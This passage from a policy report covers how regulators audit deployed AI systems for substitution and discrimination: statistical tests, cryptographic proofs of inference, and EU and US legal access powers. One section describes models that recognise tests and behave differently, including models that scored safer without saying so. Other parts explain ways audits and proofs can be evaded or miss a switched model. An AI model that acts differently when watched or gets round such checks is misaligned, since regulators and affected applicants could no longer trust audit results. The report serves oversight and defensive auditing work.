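For a closed model, the auditor has no published weights to compare with. A regulator can instead save a set of answers on the day of the audit and compare them with later ones, or use the test to compare the audit interface with the consumer product. The prompts should include cases from the audit itself, because a change that barely affects encyclopedia text might still affect loan decisions.

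Partial replacements are much harder to detect. If a company sends a tenth of its requests to another model, for instance at busy times, the distance this test measures is a hundredth of what it would be for a full replacement. Collecting answers at different times of day would improve the chances of detecting the switch.

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model needs fewer answers from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes such a method and tries it on three public services. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor collects one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the answers by how likely the copy was to produce them. If both are the same model, the service's answers should fall evenly across the ranks. The auditor needs the copy's output probabilities, so the developer of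 a closed model would have to cooperate.

A significant result from any of these tests is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model was substituted. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking companies that resell access to models, lists system prompts, sampling settings and serving software among the harmless reasons why answers differ. The tests can also miss a substitution, since models with similar designs or training can behave almost identically, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

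#### Version identifiers

A fixed version identifier in the log lets a regulator see which decisions came from the audited version and which came from a later one. This works only if the identifier covers the prompt, filters and cut-offs as well as the weights.

An identifier on its own is only a claim by the company. The company can support that claim by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's files. It can't later produce different files that match the code. An inspector with access to the files can recalculate the code to confirm that they are the ones the company committed to, but this doesn't show that those files produced a particular answer.

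### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof, a type of cryptographic proof, can establish that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the model's weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system built on this idea. The company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor then specifies a calculation, such as the difference between two groups, and the company returns the result with a proof that it used the committed data and model.

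ZkAudit worked on a small film recommender and on image classifiers. Estimating how highly the recommender ranked an item, to check for censorship, cost $0.42 with a margin of error of five percentage points and $10.59 with a margin of one point. A demographic audit of an image dataset cost $108. The most expensive audit, a "counterfactual audit", cost $8,456, but it required the company to train the model twice and prove both runs. A counterfactual query changes only the input to a finished model, so it should cost closer to what the censorship check did.

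Proofs are already practical for the small models that many lenders use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that proofs for models working on tables of data took less than a second to produce and between 135 and 327 milliseconds to check. The paper also describes how a company can reduce computation by proving only some answers and committing to the rest, so that an auditor can spot-check them. If 5% of the answers came from the wrong model, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

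Proofs for large language models have become much faster to produce, but producing one still takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with seven billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Each proof cost 6.4 cents and took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

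At that price, proving both halves of the 1,175 pairs in the sample-size example would cost about $150, take 60 hours on one processor, and produce more than 300 gigabytes of proofs. This is affordable for an occasional audit, but a company could hardly attach such a proof to every answer it gives.

Sable has two drawbacks for a regulator. First, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Second, the proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers too, because otherwise the proofs wouldn't cover the model they use.

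Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each of its proofs checks only one token and assumes the model always picks the most likely token. That could be enough for a yes-or-no decision, but not for an answer that depends on pages of reasoning. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt.

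Song's own system is meant to work with commercial services as they run now, including their hidden prompts. It saves time by checking a random sample of the computation. At the default setting, a company could get just under half of the computation or the generated tokens wrong and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch providers that save money by serving a cheaper model. That is too lax for a discrimination audit, because changing a single word can turn an acceptance into a refusal. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a one-word change in a long answer could still pass.

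Trusted hardware is another option. Some chips can certify which software they ran, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that the provider has to adopt them. Song objects that the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company.

Each proof covers only the answer it comes with. If the company proves its answers to the auditor but sends customers' requests to another model, every proof will still be valid. The regulator would therefore also need proofs for a random sample of customers' decisions, chosen after the company has committed to its log. The proofs also need to cover any filters and cut-offs applied outside the model, because otherwise they would verify only the model's score and not the final decision.

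### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect proof can't help if the committed model behaves differently when it recognises a test. How often models report that they are being tested depends heavily on the test and on how researchers ask. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring study usually identified an obvious comparison of CVs as a fairness test, but rarely mentioned fairness once the researchers disguised it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. But a model that can make this distinction when asked may not make it while assessing a CV.

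Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments that altered a model's written reasoning to add or remove the idea that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refuse more requests on a safety test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The experiments covered different models and behaviours, and none was about discrimination, so a regulator can't take a standard correction from them.

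A model that recognises tests could greatly distort the flip rate an auditor measures. Suppose a hiring model changes its decision in 6% of pairs in ordinary use but treats both applicants alike whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's pairs, the auditor will measure a flip rate of 1.2%. Testing more pairs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 6%. If the model instead became stricter with everyone when it recognised a test, the flip rate might barely change.

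Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whose work both papers on evaluation awareness discuss, found that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without ever saying they were being tested. An auditor who discarded every answer that mentioned a test would have kept all of these models' answers.

A better check is to use a counterfactual query that varies the signs of a test. The auditor submits the same pairs of near-identical CVs in two forms, once as a bare list and once as separate applications with the employer's usual prompt and attachments. If the flip rate is 1% in the first form and 5% in the second, the presentation affects the system's decisions, and the second figure is probably the better guide to real use. Some of the difference may come from the added context rather than from the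 system recognizing a test, since Karvonen and Marks found that details about an employer can produce racial gaps. Replaying logged cases avoids much of this problem because the applications are real.

White-box access allows a more direct measurement. Researchers train a probe on the model's internal activations, using prompts that state whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator, and then apply it to the audit queries. However, the probe may respond to a prompt's format instead of whether the model recognizes an evaluator. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a study of 37 open models in which the models' ability to spot tests largely tracked the format of the benchmark. Before relying on a probe, an auditor should therefore try it on real requests that look like test questions, such as a student's multiple-choice homework.

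## What access the law lets regulators demand

For the tests and checks described so far, a regulator must be able to submit its own cases, see customers' records and sometimes inspect a model's weights. A company can refuse all of this unless a law requires it to cooperate. Most investigative powers let regulators demand documents and explanations, but few explicitly cover running queries. The most detailed exception is in EU law.

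### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate them, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access it can demand. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

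| What the Commission may require | What an evaluator might do with it |
|---|---|
| A programming interface | Submit pairs, and repeat them as often as needed |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers never see, such as a model without its filters |
| Source code | Find filters or rules that treat some requests differently |
| Model weights | Train a probe on the model's activations |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Check which version answers customers' requests |
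| The ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction | Change one instruction partway through and compare what follows |

The Commission can ask for any level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must ensure that no technical limit materially impedes the evaluation. But the access has to suit the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission would struggle to justify requesting a model's weights just to measure a flip rate.

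Each decision to request access must specify the technical means and a deadline, and may set a minimum speed and throughput. Throughput can determine whether an audit is feasible. Finding a trigger present in one in 10,000 queries requires about 30,000 random queries. These would take 150 days at 200 queries a day, roughly the limit in the Italian insurance audit, but a little over eight hours at one query a second.

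The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that never sees the queries can't preserve its model's answers to them while changing the answers to other queries. It would still know which interface the evaluators were using, so the Commission would need to compare the answers with those from the ordinary product.

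The text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the steps that come before an evaluation of whether a provider is complying with the Act:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information under Article 91, and these prove insufficient.
2. The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.
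4. The Commission requests access, giving its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The Commission can skip the first step if it is investigating systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is expected to trigger such an investigation.

The Commission can therefore put its own queries to a general-purpose model, but not necessarily to the system that made a decision about someone. If an employer adds its own prompt and cut-off to a rented model, Article 92 covers the model but not the employer's additions. The permitted purposes fit a search for a hidden objective well, because the EU's code of practice for these models covers the risk of loss of control. They fit an audit for discrimination less well, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights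 only where the effects are widespread, and a biased hiring tool at one company is unlikely to qualify.

#### Safeguards for providers

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert on grounds of independence or competence.

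Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, on condition that they don't share the contents with their client.

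These rules matter for evidence from queries because a provider that had to disable its logs would have no record of its own and could check a disputed pair only against the Commission's record. The provider has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a query transcript that the findings don't cite counts as one. An evaluator should therefore keep complete transcripts and cite them in the findings.

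#### Use so far

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to change the model or withdraw it from the market, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

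Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of the Commission requesting access to a model under Article 92, so nobody yet knows how providers will respond to such a request.

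### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance. Car insurance pricing is not on the list, so the Italian quotes that Fabris and colleagues tested would not count as high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most high-risk systems.

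Their access differs a good deal from the Commission's access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets it used for training, validation and testing. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 74 does not mention weights, and it mentions programming interfaces only as a way to reach the documents and data sets remotely.

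An authority with this access could discover that a hiring model's training data came from a biased set of past decisions, but it would not have an express right to submit 1,000 pairs of applications and count how many pairs received different decisions.

Article 77 of the Act comes closer to giving such a right. It covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a high-risk system has infringed those rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The authority must involve the body closely, so an equality body could propose its own counterfactual pairs, but it would not run the test alone.

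The EU's general law on product surveillance may go further. It lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends this power to AI systems and allows authorities to use it remotely. The drafters probably had physical goods in mind, but the wording seems to let an inspector open an ordinary account with a CV-screening service and submit matched applications. An auditor needs this kind of unannounced comparison to detect manipulation. This power would not have helped in a case like Rotterdam's, where outsiders had no way to submit a profile.

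#### Systems under the AI Office

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the system and the model come from the same company or corporate group. It also made the office the sole supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The first group has exceptions, including systems that financial institutions provide under financial supervision.

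For these systems, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to the system and explain it. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. A company that resists an inspection faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The power to order access is the clearest one in the AI Act for running queries of the regulator's choosing on a deployed system, although the Act describes this access in less detail than access to models.

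The access a regulator can demand therefore depends partly on who built the system. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening product based on its own model, the AI Office could order access to the whole product. If another company built a similar product on the same model, a national authority would have to rely on Article 74 and its sampling power. National authorities also supervise employers that use either product.

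### Delayed duties, logs and sensitive data

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so although Article 74 has applied since August 2026, authorities will probably have to wait until those dates to use the powers that depend on the classification.

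The duties will not apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a CV screener in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and avoid the duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The postponed duties include logging. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask providers for the logs that providers hold.

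Such a log may not contain enough information to replay a case. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the items a log must contain, so a company might comply without saving the full prompt, the model version or the documents the system retrieved. Only remote biometric identification has a specific list, which includes the input data that led to a match. Six months is also short for a discrimination complaint. If an employer rejects someone in January and the applicant first complains in August, the log may already be gone. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order won't help if the company has already deleted the log.

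EU data protection law restricts the use of some data that an auditor needs to compare groups, including data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has let providers and users of any AI system process such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. Before that, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The company must meet several conditions:

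- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonyms, and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The first condition affects the two main kinds of discrimination audit differently. A company would find it hard to justify using real people's ethnicity to measure a flip rate, since invented applicants will often do. It would have a better case for measuring selection rates, which requires real applicants. Because the law bans access by other parties, an independent auditor may have to send calculations to the company and receive only the totals. Article 4a permits this work but does not require it, so a company can usually choose not to learn its applicants'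 ethnicity.

### Online platforms in the EU and the UK

Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission can require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain how their algorithms work. It can also inspect their premises and order access to their databases and algorithms. The Act does not mention queries, but access to an algorithm probably includes running it on inputs that the Commission chooses.

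In January 2025 the Commission asked X, formerly Twitter, for internal documents about its recommendation system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces, so that Commission staff could directly examine content moderation and how posts spread. Such an interface shows what happened to real posts, but it doesn't necessarily let an investigator change one fact about a user and run the ranking again.

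A test of that kind could answer the question that the studies of job adverts on Facebook left open because they could vary only the advert. The Commission could ask Facebook to keep the advert the same, change only the recorded sex of a sample of users and show which of them would then have seen it. The Act covers discrimination because it requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission's rules allow the auditor's tests to include experiments on algorithms.

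A regulator may not be able to use evidence gathered under one law to enforce another. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, authorities can use information from an AI Act investigation to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. Evidence the AI Office collects under its new powers can likewise be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. It's unclear how this restriction fits with Article 77, which entitles equality bodies to documents they need for their own work.

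In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to perform a specified kind of test or demonstration. Ofcom can watch the results remotely in real time. It could, for example, ask a video platform to show what it recommends to two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age. Ofcom chooses the test but the company performs it, so Ofcom would still need ordinary accounts to check that the company treats other users the same way. The power is for Ofcom's work on illegal content, child protection and related duties, and would not help a regulator investigating a lender or employer.

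### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

No general American law gives regulators access to AI systems. Federal agencies rely on older powers that cover companies of all kinds. The Federal Trade Commission can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and requires a company to produce documents and physical items, answer questions in writing or give testimony. The EEOC can subpoena evidence relevant to a charge of discrimination. Neither power includes an express right to run queries on a live system. An agency can ask a company for the results of tests it has already run, but the company may dispute the agency's power to make it run new ones.

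These powers reach the suppliers of hiring software. *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010) concerned a woman with hearing and speech impairments who had applied for a job at a supermarket that used a personality test from the software company Kronos. A federal appeals court let the EEOC obtain a wide range of material about the test from Kronos, including evidence of whether it predicted job performance. But the court did not let the agency extend its inquiry to race, because the woman's charge concerned disability. An auditor who wanted to vary several protected attributes could meet the same objection.

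Bank supervisors have more latitude because they can examine a lender without first alleging a violation. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to look for less discriminatory alternatives to lenders' credit-scoring models. This testing is closer to the Upstart monitor's work than to a subpoena for documents. But it depends heavily on an agency's priorities, and federal agencies have since moved away from disparate impact.

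#### Court discovery

Once a lawsuit has begun, each side can demand evidence from the other through discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, electronic information and physical items. Because it includes the word "test", this rule is the closest thing in general American law to a right to run queries, and both regulators and private claimants can use it.

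According to the official notes, the rule does not create a routine right of direct access to another party's computer system. A claimant has to persuade the judge that the evidence is relevant and worth the cost and intrusion. A judge would probably be more likely to grant a narrow request, such as one to submit 1,175 specified pairs to a copy of the screening software under the supervision of both sides' experts. The claimant could strengthen the request with results from outside tests that point to a problem.

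Discovery can also produce real inputs. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in November 2025 ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Such a sample would be very valuable to an auditor looking for behaviour that is rare in tests but common in use. However, the order covered only existing conversations and gave the newspapers no right to submit new prompts to the live product.

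A settlement can give a regulator access that its original powers would not. The Justice Department sued Meta in 2022 over discrimination in the delivery of housing adverts, and Meta agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who actually saw it. An independent reviewer then checked the system's results regularly. The Department didn't have to prove Meta's guilt to secure this access, but it did have to bring a case that Meta wanted to settle.

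### American rules for insurers and frontier models

Some newer rules deal with AI directly, though they mostly ask companies to test themselves and report the results.

| Rule | What the company provides | Can the regulator put its own queries to the live system? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's insurance guidance (2024) | Its own tests for unfair discrimination, on request | No express right, but examiners could ask |
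| Colorado's insurance law (2021) | Information about outside data, models and how it manages their risks | No express right |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework, reports on new models and notice of serious incidents | No |
| Federal voluntary framework (June 2026) | Access to leading models up to 30 days before release | Only with the company's agreement, and before the system is live |

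New York's financial regulator expects insurers to check whether outside data or AI produces unfair differences in prices or approvals, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. It suggests measures such as the impact ratio. Its guidance also advises insurers to secure audit rights in their contracts with suppliers. Without those rights, an insurer could be unable to answer the regulator's questions about a rented model.

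Colorado first applied its risk-management rules to life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. In 2023 its insurance division proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, as the Upstart monitor did, and investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points or more. Like New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, this test measures only disparate impact.

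California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. It addresses catastrophic risks, not discrimination, and state officials receive reports but not access to the models.

The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer might still hesitate to refuse testing, because in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Little is known about the tests, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details. Even a thorough test before release would not cover the prompts, filters and cut-offs that customers add later.

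#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create the first general federal duty to open frontier models to outside auditors. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its audit duties would depend on the developer's size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
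|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

In both cases, the developer would hire the auditor and give it timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. For the continuing assessment, the auditor would need a federal licence and would report to the government at least every six months. The auditor would also have to describe any material limit on its access, which should make it harder for a developer to quietly restrict testing.

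Access to "systems" could well include queries of the auditor's choosing, but government officials would receive the reports without getting that access themselves. The bill also lets a developer impose security rules on the yearly audit, including limits on taking notes or removing material. Strict rules would be awkward for an audit by queries, because its evidence is a long list of inputs and outputs that someone else may need to check.

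The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary go as far as suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days. The evidence for it would come largely from the developer and its auditor, because the bill's access provisions give the Secretary no separate right to query the model.

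The bill concerns risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that evade human control, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A search for hidden objectives would fit this purpose, but a test for racial bias in hiring would not. The bill would override state laws on frontier safety, such as SB 53, but leave in place generally applicable laws and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI. State discrimination law should therefore survive.

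OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

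### Trade secrets

The risk of exposing trade secrets, which companies often cite when they object to audits, is usually a stronger argument against publication than against a regulator's access. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves in place the laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities. Officials who receive such information under the AI Act, and the experts they appoint, must keep it confidential.

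American law similarly protects trade secrets. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. In a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see sensitive material, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection.

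Individuals have a weaker right than regulators to inspect a system, but European law gives them something close to a counterfactual query. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. It suggested that the company that ran the check might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

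Queries usually expose less than access to weights or source code would, but they can still reveal a secret. In the trainee-selection example, 14 queries were enough to work out the software's whole rule. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the flip rate and a description of the test while keeping the individual answers confidential. The company's own experts would still need those answers to challenge the result.

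## Proposals for giving auditors access, and how they have worked

Where the law gives regulators no clear right to run queries, outside auditors get only the access a company agrees to give. Companies usually prefer to let auditors submit inputs and read outputs, which reveals the least about the system. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for an audit.

### Whether queries are enough

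Casper and colleagues argue that query access isn't enough, and make five criticisms of audits that rely on it alone. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe.

| Criticism by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get instead of guessing |
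| Queries can't test components, such as filters, separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on queries are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should look for harm |
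| Queries reveal little about how to fix a fault | Fixing faults is an engineer's job, and doing both jobs would create a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's point about historical data is persuasive when an auditor wants to know how a lender or hospital has treated real people. But she gets the data from companies, or through regulators that insist on it. Casper and colleagues would probably call this outside-the-box access, so her audits rely on more than queries. Historical data also can't replace counterfactual queries, because it contains only the cases that happened.

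O'Neil's view that auditors needn't locate a fault suits a regulator who can order the company to find and fix it. It is less helpful to an American claimant, who under *Wards Cove* has to identify the practice that causes a disparity. She also doesn't address another warning from Casper and colleagues, that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Such a system could pass the tests consistently and still discriminate against customers.

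Cen and Alur take a position between the two, arguing that auditors should get at least black-box access, and more where the audit requires it. They argue that query results can be attributed firmly to the system, and that a regulator can use the same test on different companies' systems without redesigning it when a company retrains its model. Queries are also cheap enough to repeat often and don't require the company to hand over its code or data. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show whether a developer followed good practice, but they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary because an audit that has to work for many companies can't be tailored to the details of each system.

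Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of rule in mind. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the auditor makes further assumptions. This is a serious problem for a rule that forbids a model from ever helping with a certain crime. It matters less for a rule that limits the flip rate, because an auditor can estimate a rate from a random sample. In the earlier example, 299 random pairs with no flips were enough to show that the rate was below 1% at the usual significance level.

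Casper and colleagues also give an example in which access to a model's internals could provide reassurance that queries can't. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. The auditor can submit pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user claims to be conservative or liberal, but matching answers don't rule out different treatment on other requests. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers this way. The test would often be inconclusive, though, because a model may well encode a user's politics without that information affecting its answers.

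While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues, who report this, call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had an obvious interest in keeping its code private, but it was probably right for some audits.

### Ways to control access

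Most proposals try to give auditors more than a customer gets without letting them take the model away.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the queries | Which version | Main limits | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Approved outside auditors | Whatever the developer makes available | The weights stay on the developer's servers | The auditor, and others as the contract allows |
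| Platform-supported audit | Approved outside researchers | The ranking algorithm in use | The platform adds noise and returns only group results | The researcher, who can publish them |
| Secure site | Auditors on the developer's premises | The model itself, including its internals | Auditors can't remove the model | The auditor, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff who work inside the company | Internal versions, including models in training | The company can require redactions | The company and the evaluators, with a redacted report for the public |

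#### Research interfaces

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed giving outside researchers structured access to models through a research interface. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it.

Another proposal first gives the auditor full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditor develops and tests an evaluation on these, then submits it to run on the real system. In a hiring audit, the auditor could find mistakes in the code that swaps applicants' names before it runs on any real applications. If the company runs the final evaluation itself, the auditor still needs a way to check that the company used the right model.

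Deciding what such an interface can safely return is hard. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, but that some apparently harmless calculations could let an auditor reconstruct many more. If an auditor can see the 1,000 numbers that enter one unit of a neural network and the weighted sum that the unit calculates from them, each set of numbers gives one equation in the unit's 1,000 unknown weights. Seeing 1,000 sufficiently different sets is enough to solve for all the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone adjudicates.

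#### Audits with a platform's help

Imana and colleagues ran paired job adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn, a method that could only compare one advert with another. They later designed an audit that requires the platform's cooperation. The researcher chooses an advert and an audience. The platform's algorithm estimates how relevant the advert is to each person, a score that strongly influences who sees the advert. The platform then returns the distribution of scores for each group, with enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

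For example, the platform might report that 412 of 1,000 women and 547 of 1,000 men scored above a certain level, when the true figures were 405 and 552. The noise barely affects a gap that large, but it would obscure a gap of five people. Imana and colleagues calculated that, for one measure of fairness, protecting privacy this way would typically require a sample about four times as large.

The researcher never sees individual scores, so this method works better for comparing groups than for investigating a complaint that the system treated one person unfairly. It also relies on the platform to calculate the scores honestly.

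#### Secure sites

An auditor who works at the developer's premises can have full access to the model and use it more flexibly than through an interface. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They note that AI companies already use confidentiality agreements to stop employees leaking information and could extend these to auditors. They are less sure that, without legal backing, a company could hold auditors to these agreements as reliably as its own staff.

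### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Agreements between developers and evaluators often describe access in vague terms. For instance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such terms more precise.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
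|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, list of safeguards | A minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Sampling settings, thresholds for filters | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports of internal tests | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The access levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor looking for discrimination would need to adapt them. Charnock and colleagues' black-box level includes the option to query versions of a model without safety training or filters. Those versions help an evaluator find out what a model can do, but their flip rate may differ from that of the product customers use. The system prompt, however, would be very useful to a discrimination auditor, since racial gaps in hiring decisions can depend on which details about the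 employer the prompt includes.

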